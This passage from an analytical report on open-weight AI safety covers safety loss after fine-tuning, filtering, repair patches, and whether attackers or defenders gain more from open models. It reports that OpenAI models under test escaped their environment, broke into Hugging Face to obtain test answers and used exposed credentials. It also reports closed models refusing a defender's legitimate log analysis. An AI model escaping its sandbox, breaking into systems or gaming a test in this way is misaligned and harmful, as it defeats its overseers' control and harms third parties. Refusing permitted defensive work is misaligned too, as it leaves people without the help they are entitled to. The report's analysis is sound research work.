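The second column leaves out one of the eight models, the base model that Meta released before training it to be an assistant, because it never had the safeguards to lose. Without it, the average loss on cyberattacks almost disappears, although individual models still range from 30 points worse to 16 points better. The average loss on harmful requests shrinks but remains, and six of the seven models did worse than Meta's assistant.

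The maker of another of the eight models had deliberately removed its refusals, yet its score on harmful requests fell by only 1.9 points. Either the parent model's safeguards were already weak or the tests missed much of the damage. The Qwen derivatives showed no average loss on harmful requests and mostly got worse by refusing harmless ones. Han and Takahashi also favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so their averages don't describe Hugging Face as a whole.

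A controlled experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* found a much larger loss. Researchers fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion weights on 5,000 real customer messages about bookings. The share of harmful prompts that the models firmly refused fell from 42.6% to single digits, and the damage was worst when the messages still contained personal details. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) note in *SafeTune* that other researchers have seen harmless fine-tuning weaken safeguards in several families of open models. They argue that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage.

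Results for published medical models vary. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese, a medical derivative of Qwen3 with 8 billion weights scored 4.50 for safety, compared with 5.60 for its parent. The gap was wider for the 32-billion versions, at 4.85 against 6.40. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* compared 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts and found that seven of the medical models had fewer violations. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* covers 100 models, including medical and legal ones in wide use, and reports that the same model often improved on one safety test and got worse on another.

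A hospital therefore can't tell from the parent's test results whether a derivative is safer or less safe. It has to test the derivative itself, on requests like the ones its staff and patients will make.

### Filters and hosting platforms

A developer can avoid some of these problems by putting a safeguard outside the model. In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a separate, smaller model that classifies a user's request or the main model's answer as safe or unsafe according to a list of hazards. Meta has since published several successors, including Llama Guard 4 in April 2025, which also checks images. A company can install a new filter without retraining its main model, and the same filter can protect a derivative model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

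A filter helps a company stop its customers from misusing a model, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who has the model can easily switch the filter off. Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, is also an open-weight model, so Meta can't update the copies already in use, and a company that fine-tunes Llama Guard for its own purposes may weaken it.

Hosting companies can act for many users at once. Few people own the hardware to run a model as large as Muse Spark Open, so if the main hosts replaced a faulty version, most of its lawful users would probably get the fix without downloading anything. Casper and colleagues accept that a model becomes much less accessible when services stop offering it. They also note that people have published thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards, so hosting sites don't remove everything a safety researcher might object to.

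Warnings on a download page have had limited effect. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged for dangers such as files that could run hidden code. It found references to flagged models in 5,040 public code repositories. Some of these references are harmless, since the most frequently used flagged model is a Hugging Face test file. But one flagged text classifier appeared in 449 repositories and had 24 derivatives, only four of which had moved to a file format that can't run code when it loads.

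That fault is in the files, not the model's behaviour, and converting the files is easy. If developers ignore a warning that a download might harm their own computers, they are unlikely to do more about a warning that the model sometimes gives bad advice.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out from the start

Models are hard to fix after release, so some researchers try to fix faults beforehand. One method is staged release, in which a developer first offers limited access, watches for unexpected uses and adjusts the safeguards before publishing the weights. Meta could have done this during the ten weeks it sold access to Muse Spark 1.2, though that may not be why it waited.

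A more ambitious method is to prevent a model from learning dangerous material at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they filtered biology relevant to weapons out of the training text. They used an AI model to list suspicious terms from 24,453 specialist documents. A simple program then let through the training documents that contained fewer than two of the terms, about 91% of the total. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded all the rest. In a milder version, for the last stage of training, a small classifier checked the suspicious documents and restored the ones it classed as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

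The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. The original questions were too easy to guess, because choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time. The researchers therefore removed those that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also used a harder format in which the model never saw the choices together, and the filtered models did no better than chance in it. Filtering had no noticeable effect on the models' general knowledge.

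The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the relevant science. The filtered models still had much less of this knowledge than the unfiltered one, whereas earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps. The effects of filtering also survived harmless fine-tuning, which quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that trains a model to disrupt its own processing of dangerous topics. Derivative models should therefore retain gaps in knowledge more reliably than refusals.

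The attack was small compared with what a determined group could attempt. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip per hour. The added text was less than 0.1% of the size of the models' original training data. Someone with a larger budget and better material might succeed, but the experiment doesn't show how much more they would need.

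Filtering also didn't stop the models from answering questions about a relevant paper when the researchers put its summary in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the paper. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper might gain little from the model anyway. That is less reassuring if the model can search for papers itself and combine what it finds.

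Later research supports a narrower role for filtering. According to Casper and colleagues, it works best when a developer removes a whole field of science, and less well for niche topics or for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests. They cite OpenAI's worst-case study as finding that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss. They also doubt how well it can work in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A developer that finds a gap in its filter after release has to train another model, while the first one stays in circulation.

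### Repairs that users can make themselves

Supporters of open weights can reply that users don't have to wait for the developer. SafeTune, the free software that Seth and colleagues published, collects methods for restoring safeguards after fine-tuning. The quickest need no training. If *θ*(aligned) stands for the weights of a model after safety training and *θ*(base) for its weights before, the difference between them is a rough record of what safety training changed. A user can add some of that difference to a derivative that has lost its safeguards:

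*θ*(repaired) = *θ*(derivative) + *α*[*θ*(aligned) − *θ*(base)]

The number *α* sets the strength of the repair. If it is too large, the model may refuse harmless requests or lose some of what it learned in fine-tuning. The method also assumes that the changes responsible for safety can be separated from the rest, which researchers dispute.

Han and Takahashi offer a smaller patch based on a direction in the model's activations. Someone extracts it once from a safety-trained parent model, and anyone with a derivative of that model can then attach or remove it. On the Llama models, it raised the average score for harmful requests by about 8.5 points, more than those models had lost. Han and Takahashi don't claim it resists an attacker who knows about it, and they warn that publishing such patches risks misuse, since a similar technique can remove refusals.

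Users of a closed model can't make repairs like these, and sometimes the fault they want to fix is that the model is too cautious. In *open models open harnesses open security*, Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, describes asking Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to review the security of his team's own software. Both refused, so the team switched models. A company running an open model could have fine-tuned it to accept such requests.

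Downloaded weights also stay the same until the user replaces them. A bank that has spent months testing a model can keep using the version it tested, whereas the developer of a closed model may change it without notice, for better or worse. Users may not hear about repairs to closed products either. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic made more than 30 security-related fixes to its coding tool, Claude Code, between April and early June 2026 without publicising them. The security company Backslash found them by reading the update logs. The faults were in the tool, not the Claude model, and customers who installed the updates were better protected even if they didn't know about the fixes. But customers who had delayed an update could not easily tell that it was urgent.

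The value of being free to repair a model depends on whether people do it. Nguyen and colleagues found no sign, in the code they examined, that developers had checked where a flagged model came from or made its files safe before loading it, and some developers had turned protections off. The study covered only public code, and large companies may be more careful. Airbnb already has engineers who customise Qwen and could test and install a patch in an afternoon, while someone running a compressed copy of the same model at home may never hear that it needs one.

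## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models

Attackers and defenders of computer systems can download the same open model and remove restrictions that get in their way. In the August 2026 essay that Meta published, Zuckerberg explains why he expects defenders to gain more. He is confident about this for cyberattacks and more cautious about biological and chemical weapons.

### The balance-of-power argument

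Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligence for cybersecurity, that person could break into almost any system. If everybody had one, owners would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their systems, which would end up more secure than they are today. Attackers would have the same model, but Zuckerberg expects defenders to have more computing power and so to get more work out of it. He says defenders will also have better models in some cases. He compares this to a free society, which lets people own tools that can do harm but gives its police and armed forces more weapons and better intelligence.

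He also thinks restricting models would hurt defence. A few large organisations have strong security teams, but many systems belong to people who don't, and he wants those people to have capable models of their own. He expects AI to eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure.

For the period before that, Zuckerberg proposes that AI companies give the government partly trained versions of their new models, along with engineers, so that officials can start repairing critical systems before a release. He concedes that the government may need to use some advanced systems before anyone else does, which means that safety depends on who gets a capability first as well as on how many people eventually have it. Defenders can have better models than attackers only if somebody keeps those models from the public, so part of the advantage he expects for defenders comes from models that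 aren't open.

### What the outcome depends on

Miotti's objection to the 2024 essay, that an attacker has to get lucky only once, is easy to put into numbers. If each attempt has a chance *p* of getting in, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A company that stops 99.9% of attempts has about a 10% chance of a break-in after 100 attempts, and a 63% chance after 1,000. If AI lets attackers try ten times as often, the company must stop 99.99% of attempts to stay as safe as before. As in Anderson's symmetry result, the outcome depends on how much each side improves relative to the other.

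But after breaking in, an intruder usually has to take several more steps to reach anything valuable, and defenders who notice any one of them may be able to stop the rest. If there are ten steps and defenders have a 20% chance of noticing each, the intruder would finish unnoticed only about 11% of the time. Miotti's point therefore applies better to the first break-in than to the whole attack, provided that defenders respond in time.

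Much also depends on how quickly people install fixes. If attackers need 30 days to work out an attack from a published fix, a company that installs the fix in 20 days is safe from that attack. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the same company is exposed for 19 days, even if AI also helped to write the fix. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an argument made in September by David Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), for why AI may not speed up this part of the work much. Chismon borrowed a maxim from Halvar Flake, a security researcher, that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political. In Chismon's account, an attacker's program can easily tell whether an attack has worked, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defenders work on live systems, where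 a bad fix can shut down the business, so a person has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it.

Defenders' greater computing power may also help them less than Zuckerberg expects, because it is divided among them. If 10,000 companies together have 100 times as much computing power as one criminal group, the average company has a hundredth as much as the group, and the group can attack them one at a time. Defenders do better with shared software, since one fix to Linux can protect everyone who installs it. But many attacks start with a mistake at a single company, such as an exposed password, and defenders can't share the work of finding those.

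Security experts disagree about which side can put AI to use first. The security company NCC Group argues that defenders "can more easily use the most capable frontier models", because attackers have to avoid being caught. Chismon thinks attackers have the advantage for now, since nobody has made autonomous defence safe enough to rely on. Both could be right if defenders have better models but use them more slowly. NCC Group's argument depends on the best models staying closed, so that their providers can identify criminals and refuse them access.

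Finally, defenders will fail to stop some attacks, so it matters whether they can recover. A company with good backups can restore its systems, but it can't make stolen medical records secret again. A disease that spreads from person to person is even harder to reverse.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the agent got in through the systems that process uploaded datasets and spread through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. It reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had altered any public model.

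Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI that sorts its security alerts. Its staff then needed to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first gave the log to leading closed models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because it was full of real attack commands. According to Fortune (2026), the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and they "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days. Using its own computers also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company.

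At that point Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had broken in during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks and had turned off the filters it uses in its products, to measure the most they could do. The models had no direct access to the internet, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software around the test and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

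OpenAI's security staff noticed the unusual activity themselves, but by the time the two companies made contact, Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion. OpenAI later found that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. It shut down the prototype, which it had never meant to release, and tightened security in its test environment, although this slowed its research somewhat. It also gave Hugging Face trusted access, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work.

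### What people concluded from the incident

Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an emergency. It added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, went further and called for "broad access to AI for every defender" in a statement that OpenAI published. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but its account of being refused help is specific, and Fortune's report names the models involved.

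Zuckerberg cites the incident as an example of a company using open models to patch vulnerabilities. Hugging Face did fix the flaws, but it credits GLM-5.2 with analyzing the log, not with the fixes. The analysis helped the defender after the intruder had got in, so it is weaker support for Zuckerberg's main claim that widely available AI will harden systems before anyone attacks them.

According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, members of Congress Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the attack on Hugging Face when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The act would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. OpenAI could shut down its prototype only because the weights weren't public. But the attacking models were closed, so a ban on open weights would not have prevented the attack and would have taken away the open model that Hugging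 Face used to investigate it.

The Hugging Face case shows that safeguards on closed models can obstruct a legitimate defender when time is short, but one case can't establish how often this happens or whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it has its own AI hardware and staff whose job is to run open models. Most companies would have needed outside help to use an open model as it did.

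The case also doesn't show that defenders need public weights, because a closed model might have done the analysis if Hugging Face had already had trusted access. But a company would have to arrange that access in advance and still send sensitive data to the provider, which could also change its terms. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, warns that heavy reliance on a few closed platforms would expose the country's defences to changes in price, safety rules and export controls.

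GLM-5.2 was weaker than the models it was helping to investigate. Reading the record of an attack is probably easier than carrying one out, so defenders may not need the best model for every task. If so, open models several months behind the frontier can be useful for investigation even when they can't match the attacker in other ways.

### Attacks that used open models

Many of the AI-assisted attacks that security agencies described that autumn involved ARTEX, a free program released in July 2026. It directs AI agents through a penetration test, an attack that a system's owner authorises to find weaknesses. Attackers soon used it without authorisation. ARTEX contains no AI model, so the user has to connect it to one.

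The security company CrowdStrike found that a group it links to China had used ARTEX AI agents with a DeepSeek model against more than 200 organisations (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek*, 2026). Over 11 days in October, a single server directed attacks on organisations in at least 14 countries. CrowdStrike concluded that the group had got deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. It had this much detail partly because the attackers sometimes left the server exposed, and it recovered transcripts of what their agents had done.

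The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX in November, which JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces. Some intruders had gained privileged access within three hours of choosing a target. Attackers had stolen the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. After another attack on customers of a backup service, the attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations further down the supply chain. The FBI also warned that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill run complex attacks on several targets at once.

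Britain's NCSC said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking programs such as ARTEX "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The attackers exploited familiar kinds of weakness, and their agents used tools that a typical attacker would already have had, but the agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and could run without breaks. The NCSC thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The programs are also noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily, though future ones may be stealthier.

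On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. It did not identify the groups responsible (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). That week the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

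A rise in attacks that use AI may overstate the rise in total attacks, because existing criminals may have switched to AI tools. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that at the start of November officials had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, nevertheless expected an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months.

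A free tool is hard to withdraw once it has been released, as ARTEX shows. Its developer, who said it was meant for authorised testing, took the code down on 8 October, but somebody posted an English translation the same day. The Hacker News (2026), in *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway*, reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels that users had left visible on the internet between June and late November. Of these, 90% first appeared after the developer removed the code. The researchers counted internet addresses, so the total includes some panels twice, and many of the panels belong to researchers and professional testers. The removal may still have had some effect, since ARTEX was already spreading and might have spread faster without it. But it didn't stop the spread, and withdrawing model weights would face the same problem.

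### How much of this is due to open weights

Nobody has published the share of these attacks that depended on open weights. The FBI came closest in its November alert. It analysed copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled and found that Chinese models were the most common and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated, but it gave no percentages. ARTEX also works with Claude and GPT, so the attackers had closed alternatives.

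Attackers can use DeepSeek's open-weight models without downloading them, through an API run by DeepSeek or by another company that hosts the models. The FBI didn't distinguish API use from use of downloaded models, although a provider can cut off only attackers who use its API. Publishing the weights still matters when attackers use an API, because it lets many companies offer the model and keeps its price low.

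The FBI attributed DeepSeek Flash's popularity to its capability, its fairly low cost and its "lack of observable guardrails" when attackers presented their work as penetration testing. A closed model could have all of these qualities, so many of these attackers might still have used DeepSeek Flash if its weights had been private and it had been offered through a cheap API. Stronger safeguards would have hindered attackers who relied on the API, but anyone with the weights could have removed those safeguards through further training.

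Counting which models attackers used isn't enough by itself to measure the marginal risk of open weights, because people who can't use an open model may buy stolen or disguised access to a closed one from the illegal API resellers the NCSC mentions. Suppose 80% of AI-assisted attacks used open-weight models. If three-quarters of those attacks would have happened anyway through resold access, open weights would be responsible for only 20% of all AI-assisted attacks. If only a quarter would have happened anyway, open weights would be responsible for 60%.

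Investigators could narrow the range using transcripts and settings recovered from attackers' servers, like those CrowdStrike obtained, which may record which model an agent used and where it sent its requests. With enough of these records, an agency could report how many attackers ran their own copies of a model, how many used a hosting company and how many used resold access. It could also track what attackers do after a provider cuts them off. If most resume within a day using another model, restricting any one source will achieve little.

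### Measurements of defensive use

There is even less evidence about defenders who use open models. The available figures are mostly about AI in general. Horne said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. He credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. He didn't say how much of this work used open models, and a vendor could do it with closed ones.

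These figures also cover fixes that developers have written, whether or not users have installed them. They fit Zuckerberg's prediction that AI will harden widely used software, and for a time they seemed to favour defenders, since Martin reported in September that record patching had not come with a comparable rise in attacks. But the NCSC later found attackers succeeding through familiar weaknesses in individual organisations, such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections. Fixes to Linux don't address those weaknesses, but an open model might help a small company do so if it had someone to run the model and act on the results.

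The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces work by the institute and the NCSC on how defenders could use advanced AI to harden systems, investigate threats and automate some of their responses. The NCSC is also building Cyber Shield to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. These are plans and advice, so they don't yet show how much defenders gain.

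KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models recently solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute had built, although its designers had planted no flaw for them to find. On 1 December the NCSC responded by advising organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours. If open models stay six to seven months behind on cyber skills, the lag Barry estimated, anyone will be able to download a model with similar abilities by about the summer of 2027. The lag gives defenders time to use the stronger models first, but only if they have access to those models and can act on what the models find.

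A fair comparison would need records from defenders. Incident-response companies could report how often they use a model on their own computers, and how often a closed model refused part of an investigation. Closed developers could publish how many security teams apply for trusted access, how long approval takes and how many of their requests are still blocked. The Hugging Face case would be weak evidence for public weights if most teams got approval within a day, but much stronger evidence if small organisations usually waited weeks or never heard back.

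### Why biology may be different

Giving everyone a capable model doesn't protect them from a new disease. A company can use AI to repair its own software, but people can't use it to make themselves immune. They have to wait for a vaccine or treatment, which, as Miotti pointed out, can take years to reach them. The developers of that vaccine or treatment could use a closed model, perhaps with special permission, so they don't need the weights to be public.

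Zuckerberg partly recognises this. In his essay he proposes controls on the production and distribution of harmful materials, and faster testing and approval of new treatments. Both could help, but neither depends on a balance of power between people with AI models. His argument for openness here is more about the benefits to science, and he mentions that scientists already use open models of cells and proteins from Biohub, the research organisation he founded with his wife. But a developer could release specialised models like these without releasing the weights of a general one.

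Biology also has some advantages for defenders. A hacker can make thousands of attempts in a day from another country, but someone trying to make a biological weapon has to obtain materials and do slow laboratory work, and could fail or be discovered at each stage. A model can give advice but can't supply the materials. Zuckerberg thinks physical goods will be easier to control than knowledge, which is probably his strongest point about biology.

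He also observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a major problem with them, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cybercrime. But some groups aren't motivated by money. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, after several failed attempts to use biological weapons. It had the motive and considerable funds but lacked the skill, so this history is less reassuring about models that could supply some of that skill.

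Zuckerberg plans to adjust the strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". That is reasonable for cyberattacks, which are frequent and usually limited, so agencies can learn from early ones. It works badly for a rare event that might kill a great many people the first time. A few years without an attack would be weak evidence that the risk is low, because even if attacks happened at random at an average rate of one a year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in three years. As with the NTIA's plan, a change of strategy after an attack would affect only later releases.

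Someone could therefore accept Zuckerberg's argument about cybersecurity and still oppose publishing a model that is dangerous in biology. But a general-purpose model has its cybersecurity and biology abilities in one set of weights. Filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, might let a developer leave out the most dangerous biology while keeping the programming skills that defenders need. Nobody has shown that this works against a well-funded attacker, or in a model as capable as the ones companies now release.
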